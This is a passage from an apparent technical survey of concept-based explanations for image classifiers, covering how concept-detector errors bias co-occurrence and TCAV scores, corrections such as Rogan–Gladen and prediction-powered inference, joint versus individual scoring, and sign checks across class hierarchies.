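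Feng and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model relies on a concept when they changed the model. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a vector for each class name. For ten classes, the images CLIP assigned to the class contained irrelevant concepts too often, such as "head" and "ear" for "bottle". The researchers subtracted a tenth of the irrelevant concept's vector from the class's vector. The irrelevant concepts then appeared less often in the images assigned to the class, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.70. This is evidence that the class vectors contained something related to those concepts, but the gain is small, and the subtracted vector is itself a stand-in for the concept.

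Feng and colleagues also argue that TCAV measures necessity, because an averaged version of it approximates the class-conditioned measure. Their proof covers only the network's last layer, and for the two scores to agree within 0.1, it requires every image assigned to the class to lie within about three degrees of the class's weight vector. Few real classes are likely to be that compact, so the two scores can differ considerably in practice.

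### How wrong decisions change a rate

The class-conditioned measure depends on one number, the share t of the class's images that contain the concept. An analyst who uses the detector observes a different share, q. Let s be the detector's sensitivity and r its false-positive rate within the class. The detector marks a fraction s of the images with the concept and a fraction r of the others, so

q = s · t + r · (1 − t) = r + (s − r) · t.

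On the scale from −1 to +1, the true score is 2t − 1 and the observed score is 2q − 1. Substituting gives

observed score = (s − r) × true score + (s + r − 1).

Multiplying by s − r shrinks the score, and adding s + r − 1 shifts it, which can change its sign. Suppose 60% of a class's images contain the concept, so the true score is +0.20, and the detector has a sensitivity s of 0.70 and a false-positive rate r of 0.05. It marks 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 44% of the images, so the observed score is −0.12. This detector reverses the sign whenever between 50% and 69% of the class's images contain the concept.

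A less accurate detector can avoid this error. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, the shift is zero and the observed score is +0.08, which is too small but has the right sign. The shift is zero whenever the detector's miss rate equals its false-positive rate. An analyst who only needs to know whether most of a class's images contain the concept can set the detector's threshold to make these two rates equal.

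Most recent work on this calculation concerns language models that grade the answers of other models. The grader replaces the detector, "correct" replaces the concept, and the graded model replaces the class. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below r / (r + 1 − s), because false positives then outnumber misses, and too low when the true rate is above it. For the detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the dividing point is 14%.

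### Comparing two classes

If the error rates are the same in two classes, the shift cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − r, so it keeps its sign as long as the detector is better than guessing. With the same detector, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 13. In medical statistics, this factor is called Youden's index, usually written J.

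If a detector's error rates differ between classes, they can reverse which class appears to contain a concept more often. Suppose an analyst asks whether stripes are more common in images classified as "cardigan" or as "T-shirt". The detector detects 90% of the striped garments in both classes, but it often labels ribbed knitting as stripes, so its false-positive rate is much higher for cardigans.

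| Predicted class | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 30% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 48% |
| T-shirt | 40% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 39% |

Stripes are 10 points rarer on the cardigans but appear 9 points more common. With a false-positive rate of 5% in both classes, the cardigans' observed rate would have been 30.5%. The extra false positives raised it by 17.5 points. Any false-positive rate above about 17% for cardigans reverses the comparison.

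Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. A language model graded the answers of two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the grader accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's, and put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The 95% confidence interval for that deficit was 7.9 to 17.3 points, so the result looked well established. But an interval calculated only from the decisions of a grader or concept detector accounts only for chance in the selection of questions or images.

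### Errors in the other two measures

For the symmetric measure, the formula is almost the same. If the detector's error rates are equal inside and outside the class,

E[hd] = (s − r) · E[hc] + (s + r − 1) · E[h].

The shift now depends on how common the class is. The covariance has no such shift and only shrinks to s − r times its original value, so it keeps its sign if the error rates are equal.

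The concept-conditioned measure averages over the images the detector marks, so the detector's accuracy among those images matters most, and it is low for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of all images, and the target assigns 70% of these and 2% of the other images to the class. The true score is +0.40. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 correctly marks 8% of all images and wrongly marks 4.5%, so only 64% of the marked images contain the concept. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the target's predictions, the class makes up 0.64 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.02 = 45.5% of the marked images, which gives an observed score of −0.09.

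Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination have the same problem when they must guess which group a person belongs to. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) analyses the measured difference in a classifier's decisions between two groups when a second classifier predicts the group. If the second classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's decisions within each true group, the error in the measured difference is proportional to the true difference and to the second classifier's error rates. Otherwise, the error is harder to predict. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that assigning people to groups by applying a threshold to their predicted probabilities can make the difference look larger or smaller than it is, depending on how the decisions vary with those probabilities within each true group.

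The condition often fails for concept detectors that share the target's layers, because when the target misclassifies a dog as a Persian cat, the feline detector tends to misclassify it as feline too. These shared errors raise the observed association between "feline" and "Persian cat".

### Correcting a rate with known error rates

An analyst who knows s and r can solve the formula for the true rate:

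t = (q − r) / (s − r).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers the true rates in all the examples above when the analyst uses the right error rates for each class. The true rate is (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.30 for the cardigans and (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.40 for the T-shirts.

Correcting with error rates averaged over both classes gives a worse result than no correction. The pooled false-positive rate of 0.175 gives 42% for cardigans and 30% for T-shirts. The difference, which was already wrong, grows from 9 points to 12 because the correction divides it by 0.725. Fiedler saw the same effect with the biology questions when he corrected both models with error rates measured on Qwen's answers. Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.

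The class-conditioned measure requires only the corrected rate inside the class. The other two also require the corrected rate among images outside the class. The target's predictions are known for every image, so these two rates and the size of the class determine all three measures. Even after correction, the concept-conditioned measure is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-positive rate if the concept is rare. In the example with a true score of +0.40, overestimating that rate by one percentage point changes the corrected score to +0.59, and underestimating it by one point changes the score to +0.26.

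The error rates usually come from a small labelled sample, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Suppose the detector runs on N images without labels, and the labelled sample has m₁ images with the concept and m₀ without it. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/N + t² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² · r(1 − r)/m₀ ] / (s − r)².

The labelled images without the concept often matter most for the precision of a corrected score. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the test's false-positive rate, which was measured on only 32 women without HIV, so testing more women in the main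 survey would barely have reduced the standard error.

Dividing by (s − r)² also makes the correction unstable for poor detectors. If s − r is 0.2, chance errors in q become five times as large. If s equals r, the detector's decisions contain no information about the concept and the formula divides by zero.

The corrected rate can fall below 0% or above 100%. For example, it is negative if the detector marks 4% of a class's images and its estimated false-positive rate is 5%. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero. A rate well outside this range suggests that the error rates were estimated on images unlike those in the class. Replacing a negative rate with 0% hides this evidence, so the analyst should report the original value too.

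If no one can measure an error rate precisely, the analyst can repeat the correction over a range of plausible values. *From Alarms to Probabilities* does this for human reviewers who classify vibration recordings from industrial machines, assuming a false-positive rate of 5–10% for groups of clear recordings and 15–30% for a group with many difficult ones. For the cardigans, raising the false-positive rate from 0.25 to 0.35 would lower the true rate from 35% to 24%. That whole range is below the T-shirts' 40%, so the order of the classes doesn't depend on the exact false-positive rate.

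### Adding the average error from labelled images

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the detector's rate on the unlabelled images and subtract the average amount by which the detector exceeds the human labels on a labelled sample:

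corrected rate = average of d on the unlabelled images − average of (d − c) on the labelled images.

Here "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Suppose the target assigns 10,000 images to "cardigan", and someone labels a random 300 of them and finds stripes in 90. The detector marks 81 of these 90 and 63 of the other 210. It has 63 false positives and 9 misses, so its rate is too high by (63 − 9)/300 = 18 percentage points. Subtracting 18 from the observed 48% gives a corrected rate of 30%.

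The estimate is correct on average for any detector, however poor. A better detector makes it more precise. With N unlabelled and n labelled images, the standard error is

√( variance of (d − c) / n + variance of d / N ).

Since N is large, the standard error depends mostly on the variance of the detector's mistakes. For the cardigan detector this variance is 0.208, while the variance of the labels is 0.210. The standard error is therefore 0.027, no better than the 0.026 the analyst would get by averaging the 300 labels alone. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 lowers the standard error to 0.014, about what 1,100 labels would give without a detector.

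The gain is smaller when the class has fewer images. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. If an analyst labels 300 of these and runs the better detector on the remaining 1,000, the standard error is about 0.020.

To compare classes, the analyst corrects each class with its own labelled sample. With 300 labels per class, the corrected difference between cardigans and T-shirts is −10 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. With 100 labels per class, the interval would just reach zero. On the scale from −1 to +1, the difference and its interval both double.

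### Weighting the detector by its quality

The cardigan detector does contain some information about stripes, but the plain method gives its decisions too much weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight λ for the detector:

corrected rate = average of c on the labelled images + λ × (average of d on the unlabelled images − average of d on the labelled images).

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the same as the plain method's estimate. The best λ depends mainly on how closely d follows c, and the analyst can estimate it from the labelled sample. The best λ is 0.49 for the cardigan detector and 0.84 for the better one.

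The table gives the standard errors for 10,000 images, 300 of them labelled, and a true rate of 30%.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, false-positive rate 0.30 | Sensitivity 0.95, false-positive rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Weighted version | 0.022 | 0.013 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction with the poorer detector gives a much less precise estimate than ignoring the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the correction's variance in large samples is always higher than that of plain prediction-powered inference, unless the detector is perfect. They also prove that no standard method for yes/no labels improves on the weighted version of prediction-powered inference without further assumptions.

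They tested the methods on human votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Language models predicted the votes, and the researchers treated a random 10% as labelled. The weighted method's 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen correction's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a rate that must lie between 0% and 100%. Even the weighted method's intervals are wide because the labelled samples had only about 40 to 50 votes each.

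### What the corrections assume

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because it remains valid when the concept is more common in the labelled sample than in the images under study. If half of the labelled cardigan images were striped, the detector's average error on them would be 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 10 points instead of 18, and prediction-powered inference would give 38% instead of 30%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 30%, because it uses the error rates for striped and plain garments separately.

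This advantage depends on the error rates being the same in both collections. If the labelled cardigans are smooth and the others ribbed, both methods fail. In most concept explanations, the analyst can avoid this problem by drawing the labelled images at random from those that the target assigns to the class. This satisfies the main assumption of prediction-powered inference, and its weighted version is then the better choice. The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when the labels have to come from elsewhere, or when the concept is so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any examples.

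Using one labelled sample for several classes removes the advantage of prediction-powered inference. Fiedler shows that if the method borrows labels from another group, assuming equal error rates, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula and has to divide by s − r. He recommends reporting s − r for each group, and the difference between groups, with confidence intervals. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing labels can mislead. On mathematics questions, the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the grader's s − r did not clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The weighted method, with separate labels for each model, put it less than one point behind.

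Even with separate labels, the weighted method estimated Gemma's lead in the biology case at 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8. It got the sign right, but the intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler attributes the error to the poor grader. A chance imbalance in the labelled questions is another possible reason, since he used a single random split and the method relies mostly on the labels when the grader is poor.

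Correcting each condition separately can also leave a comparison undecided. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each of two conditions in a test of language models. The difference between them fell from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The paper concludes that the corrected result can't support a headline claim. The raw difference looked more decisive only because it left out the uncertainty about the scorer's mistakes.

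In small samples, a detector may make no mistakes of one kind. If it finds all ten striped garments, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the variance formula gives that estimate no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts when they calculate the interval, which gives 11 out of 12, or 92%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts uncertain error rates to a plausible range. Under that restriction, it chooses the true rate and error rates that make the observed labels and decisions most probable. This method helps only if the true error rates lie within the range.

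The labelled images must also be new to the detector. If it trained on them, it will make fewer mistakes on them than on other images, and the correction will be too small. An analyst who doesn't have enough labels for two separate sets can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). It trains several detectors, each on part of the labels, and measures each one's errors on the labelled images it wasn't trained on. Zrnic and Candès found that this gives more precise results than training on some of the labels and using the rest for the correction.

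### Using graded outputs

An analyst can often get a more precise rate by keeping the detector's graded output. For example, BLIP-2's answers to eleven versions of a question give a count from 0 to 11, and a threshold of six treats a count of 6 the same as a count of 11. In the method Chen and colleagues describe for such ratings, the analyst uses the labelled sample to estimate how often the concept is present at each count, then replaces every image's count with the matching estimate. The corrected rate is the average of these estimates over all images plus the average remaining error on the labelled images.

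In their simulations with a three-level rating and a continuous true value, all the corrected methods gave valid intervals. The intervals were shortest when the method estimated each level separately or fitted a flexible curve. With twelve possible counts and 300 labels, some counts would have only a few labelled images, so a smooth curve is probably safer than twelve separate estimates.

The graded output may contain information about the class as well as the concept. This doesn't bias the corrected rate if the analyst fits a separate curve for each predicted class, using a random labelled sample from that class. A single curve for all classes would bring back the ribbed-cardigan problem, because a count of 6 might usually come from stripes on a T-shirt but from ribbing on a cardigan.

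## Scoring several related concepts at once

The scores described so far treat one concept at a time, but an analyst usually has several concepts that overlap. A Persian cat is feline, long-haired and flat-faced, so detectors for these three concepts respond to many of the same photographs. The analyst can score each concept alone, or score them jointly so that each score measures the effect of one concept with the others held fixed. The two methods can give the same concept scores with opposite signs, even if every detector is perfect.

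### Opposite signs from the same detectors

Bai and colleagues give an example with the output y = x₀ + x₁ and two concepts, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The gradient of y is (1, 1), the gradient of c₀ is (1, 0), and the gradient of c₁ is (1, 0.1). With the single-concept formula, c₀ scores 1/1 = 1 and c₁ scores 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09.

The joint scores for c₀ and c₁ are the numbers a and b for which y = a·c₀ + b·c₁. Matching the x₁ terms gives 0.1b = 1, so b = 10. Matching the x₀ terms gives a + b = 1, so a = −9.

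Each score is the effect of a different change to the input:

| Change | Δx₀ | Δx₁ | Effect on c₀ | Effect on c₁ | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that raises c₀ by 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Smallest change that raises c₁ by 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | +0.99 | +1 | +1.09 |
| Raise c₀ by 1 and hold c₁ fixed | 1 | −10 | +1 | 0 | −9 |
| Raise c₁ by 1 and hold c₀ fixed | 0 | 10 | 0 | +1 | +10 |

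All four results are correct. An individual score measures what happens when a concept increases and related concepts increase with it, so the analyst needs the individual score for "feline" to find out whether a classifier responds to felines at all. A joint score measures what the concept contributes apart from the others. If the analyst wants to know whether long fur accounts for the response to felines, they need a joint score for "feline" and "long-haired".

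The joint changes in this example are about ten times as long as the individual ones. In a real network, such a large change may produce activations that no photograph would. Joint scores are also more sensitive to detector errors. If the detector for c₁ learns x₀ − 0.1x₁ instead, its gradient turns by only 11 degrees, but the joint scores become +11 and −10. The individual scores barely change and are now 1 and 0.89.

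The cosine similarity between the detectors' gradients shows how serious this problem is. Suppose both gradients have length 1, their cosine similarity is ρ, and the individual scores are s₁ and s₂. The first concept's joint score is then

(s₁ − ρs₂) / (1 − ρ²).

If the gradients are perpendicular, ρ is 0 and the joint score equals the individual one. As ρ approaches 1, the formula divides by a smaller number, which magnifies any error in s₁. The error becomes 1.3 times as large at ρ = 0.5, 5 times as large at 0.9, and about 100 times as large at 0.995, the value in the example.

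### The comparison on bird photographs

Bai and colleagues compared the two methods on the bird photographs. Joint scoring cut the share of labelled attributes in the top 30 from 98.2% to 31.5%, barely above the 27% expected from a random ranking. In the top 50, the share was 50.5% with joint scoring, against 45% for a random ranking. They conclude that joint scores do not match people's view of which concepts are important.

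A good joint score can differ from the list of visible attributes. If every species with a red breast also has a red crown, the breast may add no information beyond the crown. Its joint score should then be near zero, even though the breast is visible.

However, random error would also produce a result this close to chance. The 112 detectors shared their starting weights and had species-level labels, so many of their gradients are probably similar. Joint scoring would then greatly magnify small detector errors. Retraining the detectors and recalculating the joint scores would distinguish these explanations. The scores would be mostly noise if the rankings changed completely, but if the rankings stayed the same, the scores would be measuring something that the attribute list does not record. The comparison shows only that joint scores agree less with visible attributes, not that they describe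 the classifier less well.

### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues compared individual and joint scores on simulated images of coloured shapes. Of 100 concepts, only 15 influenced the networks' activations, and they measured each one's true importance by changing it in the simulation. When they raised the correlation between some of the irrelevant concepts and relevant ones from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to these irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold.

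In this simulation, correlated concepts distorted the individual scores but not partial R², a standard joint measure of how much of the variation in the activations a concept explains beyond all the other concepts. However, a shortage of images did distort partial R². Even when the concepts were uncorrelated, it gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as the paper's own joint method did. In one late layer, it needed about 5,000 images to become as accurate as the paper's method was with about 250.

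*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) defines marginal and conditional importance in terms of statistical independence. A concept has marginal importance if the classifier's output depends on it statistically, and conditional importance if the output still depends on it once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may have marginal importance for "dog" because dogs often carry sticks, but no conditional importance once "tail" and "paws" are known.

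The marginal and conditional definitions were both tested on pictures of coloured digits. The number of blue zeros affected the number of green fives, which in turn affected the number of red threes. The numbers of blue zeros and red threes were therefore associated, but not once the number of green fives was known. With enough pictures, the conditional test recovered this structure from counts made by a network that was over 99% accurate. With only 100 pictures, the test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives. The marginal ranking was stable from 100 to 1,600 pictures.

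On animal photographs, the marginal test agreed with a reference list of important concepts slightly better than the conditional test did (F1 of 0.65 versus 0.57), but each score had a spread of 0.11, so the difference is inconclusive. Joint scoring did not collapse here as it did on the birds, possibly because Teneggi and Sulam use about 20 concepts instead of 112.

Rane and colleagues also studied a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. When they scored each concept alone, employment status ranked highest after age itself, presumably because older people are more likely to be retired. Their joint method attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's output to age and less than 1% to employment status. A statistical test that held age and seven other concepts fixed found no clear dependence on employment status, but the joint method also holds other concepts fixed,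 so the test is not fully independent support for it. The evidence on sex, which ranked just below employment status when scored alone, is more independent because it comes from the network's errors, which were almost the same on a test group chosen to differ in sex from the training data as on a matched control group.

### Holding a concept fixed with an imperfect detector

An analyst can also compute a co-occurrence score while holding another concept fixed. To separate "stick" from "tail", the analyst compares images with and without sticks, first among images with a tail and then among images without one. Errors in the tail detector limit how well this works.

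Suppose half of 1,000 images show a tail. The classifier predicts "dog" for 90% of these and 10% of the others, whether or not the image also shows a stick. Sticks appear in 40% of the images with a tail and 10% of those without. A tail detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 leaves 550 images unmarked, 100 of which show a tail. Among these 550 images, the classifier predicts "dog" for 48% of those with a stick and 20% of those without. The stick seems important only because the detector missed some tails. Labelling a sample of these images for both concepts would reveal the problem.

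### When many detectors respond to the same images

When the list of concepts is long, many detectors may respond to the same image. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in networks that classify tissue samples. These networks divide a large microscope image, called a slide, into small patches. A vision-language model scores each patch for 989 concepts, such as "clear cytoplasm", and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from the scores.

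The researchers used a simulation to find out how good the concept scores must be for the right concept to come out on top.

1. They generated 300 training slides and 100 test slides for each of two classes, A and B. Each slide had 20 patches, and each patch had 989 concept scores.
2. One concept was the true one. Its scores followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of δ in class A and 0 in class B. They chose δ to give the desired AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections) for telling class A patches from class B patches. An AUROC of 0.75 requires δ ≈ 0.95.
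3. A chosen number of other concepts were spurious. Their scores were also higher in class A, with AUROCs drawn at random around a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They represent wrong concepts whose detectors respond to the same patches.
4. The remaining concepts had random scores unrelated to the class.
5. The researchers trained a classifier on all the scores together and ranked the concepts by their contribution to its predictions.

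They repeated each setting 100 times with new data and calculated the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the true concept, which is the average of its scores when first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. With an AUROC of 0.75 and at least 15 spurious concepts, the MRR was at most about 0.3, so the true concept came first in no more than about 30% of the repetitions.

Much of this result follows from the design. With an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of the spurious concepts have an AUROC above 0.75. Among 15 spurious concepts, two or three would typically separate the classes better than the true one. Even a ranking by the exact AUROCs would have an MRR of only about 0.37. A better scoring formula can't solve this problem, because nothing in the scores identifies which concept is the true one. The spurious scores were also independent of one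 another within each class, whereas real detectors that respond to the same visual pattern probably make related mistakes, so the figure of 15 is not a general limit.

### Real pathology models

Lazard and colleagues then measured how often real detectors overlap. For each of 200 kidney-related concepts, they collected 200 patches that showed the concept and 200 controls, and scored them with PathGen-CLIP-L, a pathology vision-language model. The average AUROC for the correct concept was 0.731, which slightly overstates performance because they took the best result among terms with the same meaning. On average, 83 concepts from the full list identified each concept's patches with an AUROC of at least 0.65. Some were legitimately related, such as "clear cell" for "clear cytoplasm", but the researchers consider most of them likely errors.

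SpLiCE reduced the overlap between the concepts. It describes each image as a combination of a few concepts, chosen to best reproduce the model's representation of the image, with no negative amounts and a penalty for using many concepts. With about 25 concepts per patch, the number of concepts that identified a given concept's patches fell from 83 to 1.9. The average AUROC for the correct concept also fell, to 0.582, which is not much better than guessing.

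The explanations still improved. The researchers turned the highest-ranked concepts into short descriptions of 11 tissue classes and compared them with descriptions based on the medical literature. A language model graded the match, and its grades correlated strongly with a pathologist's (0.87). The average F1 score was 0.11 with the original similarity scores, 0.09 with random concepts, 0.31 with only the 25 highest scores per patch, and 0.47 with SpLiCE. A faster version that applied SpLiCE once to each whole slide scored 0.50.

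The score also depended on the vision-language model. The faster version scored 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, although classifiers built on all three distinguished the tissue classes well. A model can therefore support good classification without producing good concept scores.

SpLiCE considers all the concepts jointly, but it selects only a few and can't give any of them a negative amount. This prevents large opposite values like −9 and +10 in its description of an image, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one on birds. Like the bird test, the tissue test can't show which features the classifier uses, because it compares the scores with what experts expect to see.

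### Why overlapping scores do not add up

De Santis and colleagues warn against adding concept scores as if they were shares of a prediction, such as 60% "wheel" and 40% "car", because concepts can be correlated or one can include the other. Suppose wheels contribute 6 points to a logit and the rest of the car contributes 4. Scored separately, "wheel" gets 6 and "car" gets 10. These scores add up to 16, although the logit rose by only 10, because the sum counts the wheels twice.

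The same happens in the example with c₀ and c₁. Raising x₀ by 1 raises both concepts by 1 and the output by 1, but the individual scores add up to 2.09. The joint scores, −9 and 10, correctly add up to 1, but it would make little sense to say that one concept is responsible for −900% of the change and the other for 1,000%.

Methods that do produce shares need a rule for dividing what the concepts have in common. Suppose two concepts each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and an activation equals their sum. If the analyst starts with the first concept, it explains 90% of the activation's variance, and the second adds the remaining 10%. Starting with the second concept reverses the shares. Rane and colleagues give the common part to the concept with the larger weight in their model. This suits a search for shortcuts because it produces few false alarms, but a concept that the network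 uses can receive almost no share if a similar one has a slightly larger weight.

Lazard and colleagues divide the classifier's output into contributions from the concepts and a remainder. These add up exactly to the output, but they would do so for any description of the image, even a poor one, so the exact total is not evidence that the division is right.

### Grouping, reporting and retraining

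The analyst can avoid some of these problems by merging near-duplicates before scoring. Lazard and colleagues merged terms with nearly identical representations when they built their list. But terms with similar representations can differ in meaning, as "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds" do, even though PathGen-CLIP-L represents them almost identically. If two terms mean the same thing, the analyst can train one detector for both. If they differ in meaning but the detectors can't distinguish them, the report should give one score for the group and name both terms. The analyst should score a parent concept and its child, such as "feline" and "Persian cat", separately and should not add the scores.

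The report should also include the correlations between the detectors' outputs and, for gradient scores, the cosine similarities between their gradients. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses the example of "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Linear probes learn similar directions for these concepts because they often appear together in pictures of men. A labelled sample shows how strongly the concepts themselves are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3 between the labels but 0.7 between the detectors' outputs, the detectors are partly confusing the concepts. The paper adjusts the directions until they are nearly perpendicular, which would also bring individual and joint scores closer together. This adjustment is reasonable for concepts with distinct meanings, such as beards and neckties, but not for concepts that overlap in meaning.

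Finally, the analyst can retrain all the detectors several times, with new random seeds and image samples, and compare the rankings. The table shows how to interpret a concept's individual and joint scores together.

| Scored alone | Scored jointly | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High in every retraining | The concept contributes something the others do not |
| High | Near zero in every retraining | Other concepts on the list account for its effect |
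| High | Sign changes between retrainings | The detectors can't separate it from related concepts, so only a group score is justified |
| Near zero | High in every retraining | A related concept with the opposite effect hides it |

These interpretations assume that the detectors have already passed the tests for shortcuts, which retraining alone does not reveal.

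## Checking the signs of scores across related classes

A class hierarchy lets the analyst predict the signs of many concept scores before computing them. WordNet places thirteen ImageNet classes under "feline", so scores from a "feline" detector should have one sign for "Persian cat" and "cheetah" and a different sign for "fire engine". The analyst writes down the expected signs, computes the scores and looks for disagreements. Any disagreement is caused by the detector, the target model, the score or the expectation itself. The expected signs should be written down first because people can explain almost any sign once they have seen it.

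### Expected signs for each kind of pair

In a tree, two categories don't overlap unless one contains the other. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe these relations using two sets, C for the images that contain the concept and T for the images that the target assigns to the class. They call the concept necessary if T lies inside C, sufficient if C lies inside T, and "negative necessary" if the sets don't overlap. If the target is accurate, "feline" is necessary for the class "Persian cat", and "Persian cat" is sufficient for the class "feline". "Siamese cat" and "Persian cat" don't overlap, and neither do "feline" and "fire engine", so these relations can't distinguish a sibling from an unrelated category.

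The table gives the expected scores for a perfectly accurate classifier and 1,000 equally common classes. ImageNet has no "feline" class, so a prediction of any of its thirteen feline classes counts as "feline".

| Score | Parent concept: "feline" for Persian cat | Child concept: "Persian cat" for feline | Sibling: "Siamese cat" for Persian cat | Unrelated: "feline" for fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
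| Class-conditioned measure | +1 | −0.85 | −1 | −1 |
| Concept-conditioned measure | −0.85 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Symmetric measure | +0.976 | +0.976 | +0.996 | +0.972 |
| Covariance | +0.004 | +0.004 | Just below 0 | Just below 0 |
| Gradient of the class's logit | Usually + | Usually + | Open | Open |
| Gradient of the logit minus the average logit | + | + | Usually + | Usually − |
| Gradient of the class's probability | Open | + | Usually − on photographs of cats | Weakly − |

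The symmetric measure is useless for this test because it is positive in every column. TCAV scores follow the row for the class's logit, with 0.5 as the neutral value, because Kim and colleagues count how often the logit's gradient is positive.

A pair of sibling classes can be positive under one score and negative under another without either score being wrong. For example, hardly any photograph shows both a Siamese and a Persian cat, so the conditioned measures are −1 for this pair. But the two breeds share ears, whiskers and fur, so a change that makes an image look more like a Siamese cat will often raise the Persian logit too.

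### One pair with two correct signs

The −0.85 for "Persian cat" given "feline" looks like a sign error because the prediction is about 77 times as common among felines as in the whole collection. The score is negative because the thirteen feline classes share the feline images equally, so the target assigns only 1/13 of those images to "Persian cat", and 2/13 − 1 = −0.85. That share is 7.7%, whereas "Persian cat" makes up 0.1% of all images.

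To recover the expected sign, the analyst can subtract the class's average over all images, which is 2/1,000 − 1 = −0.998. The difference is +0.15 for "feline" and −0.002 for "wolf". This signal weakens as the concept gets broader. If a parent had 400 equally common child classes, each child would be predicted only 2.5 times as often as its base rate.

Gradient scores have a similar problem when they use probabilities because, as in the earlier example with two breeds, a class's probability can fall while its logit rises. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.3 for Persian cat, 0.6 for Siamese cat and 0.1 for Pekinese dog, and becoming more feline changes their logits at rates of 1, 2 and −1. The average rate, weighted by the probabilities, is

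0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.4.

The Persian cat probability changes at a rate of 0.3 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.12. The Siamese probability rises at a rate of 0.36, so the combined probability of the two breeds rises at a rate of 0.24. We can firmly predict the sign of this combined change, because the combined probability rises whenever the feline logits rise more on average than the others, with each logit weighted by its class's probability.

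The sign of a single logit's score is less firm, because a network's probabilities stay the same if it adds an equal amount to every logit. Suppose that amount rises at a rate of 3 as the image becomes more feline. The three rates become 4, 5 and 2, and the score for "Pekinese dog" changes from negative to positive although the network's predictions stay the same. An analyst can remove this ambiguity by subtracting the average of all the logits or by comparing the class with one other class. For "feline", the analyst can expect the Persian cat logit to rise relative to the fire engine logit, even if both rise.

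### The feline–wolf test

Feng and colleagues ran this kind of test on ResNet-18, a small standard network trained on ImageNet. They compared the concepts "wolf" and "Felidae", the cat family, across the thirteen feline classes (281 to 293).

Feng and colleagues tested both directions. In the first, the target predicted individual classes, such as "cheetah", and they computed the class-conditioned measure for each concept. They expected high scores for "Felidae", which is necessary for all of these classes, and low scores for "wolf". In the second direction, the individual felines were the concepts, and the prediction was either "Felidae" or "wolf". They expected the concept-conditioned measure to be high for "Felidae", because being a cheetah is sufficient for being a feline, and low for "wolf". The network's scores followed the expected pattern in both directions.

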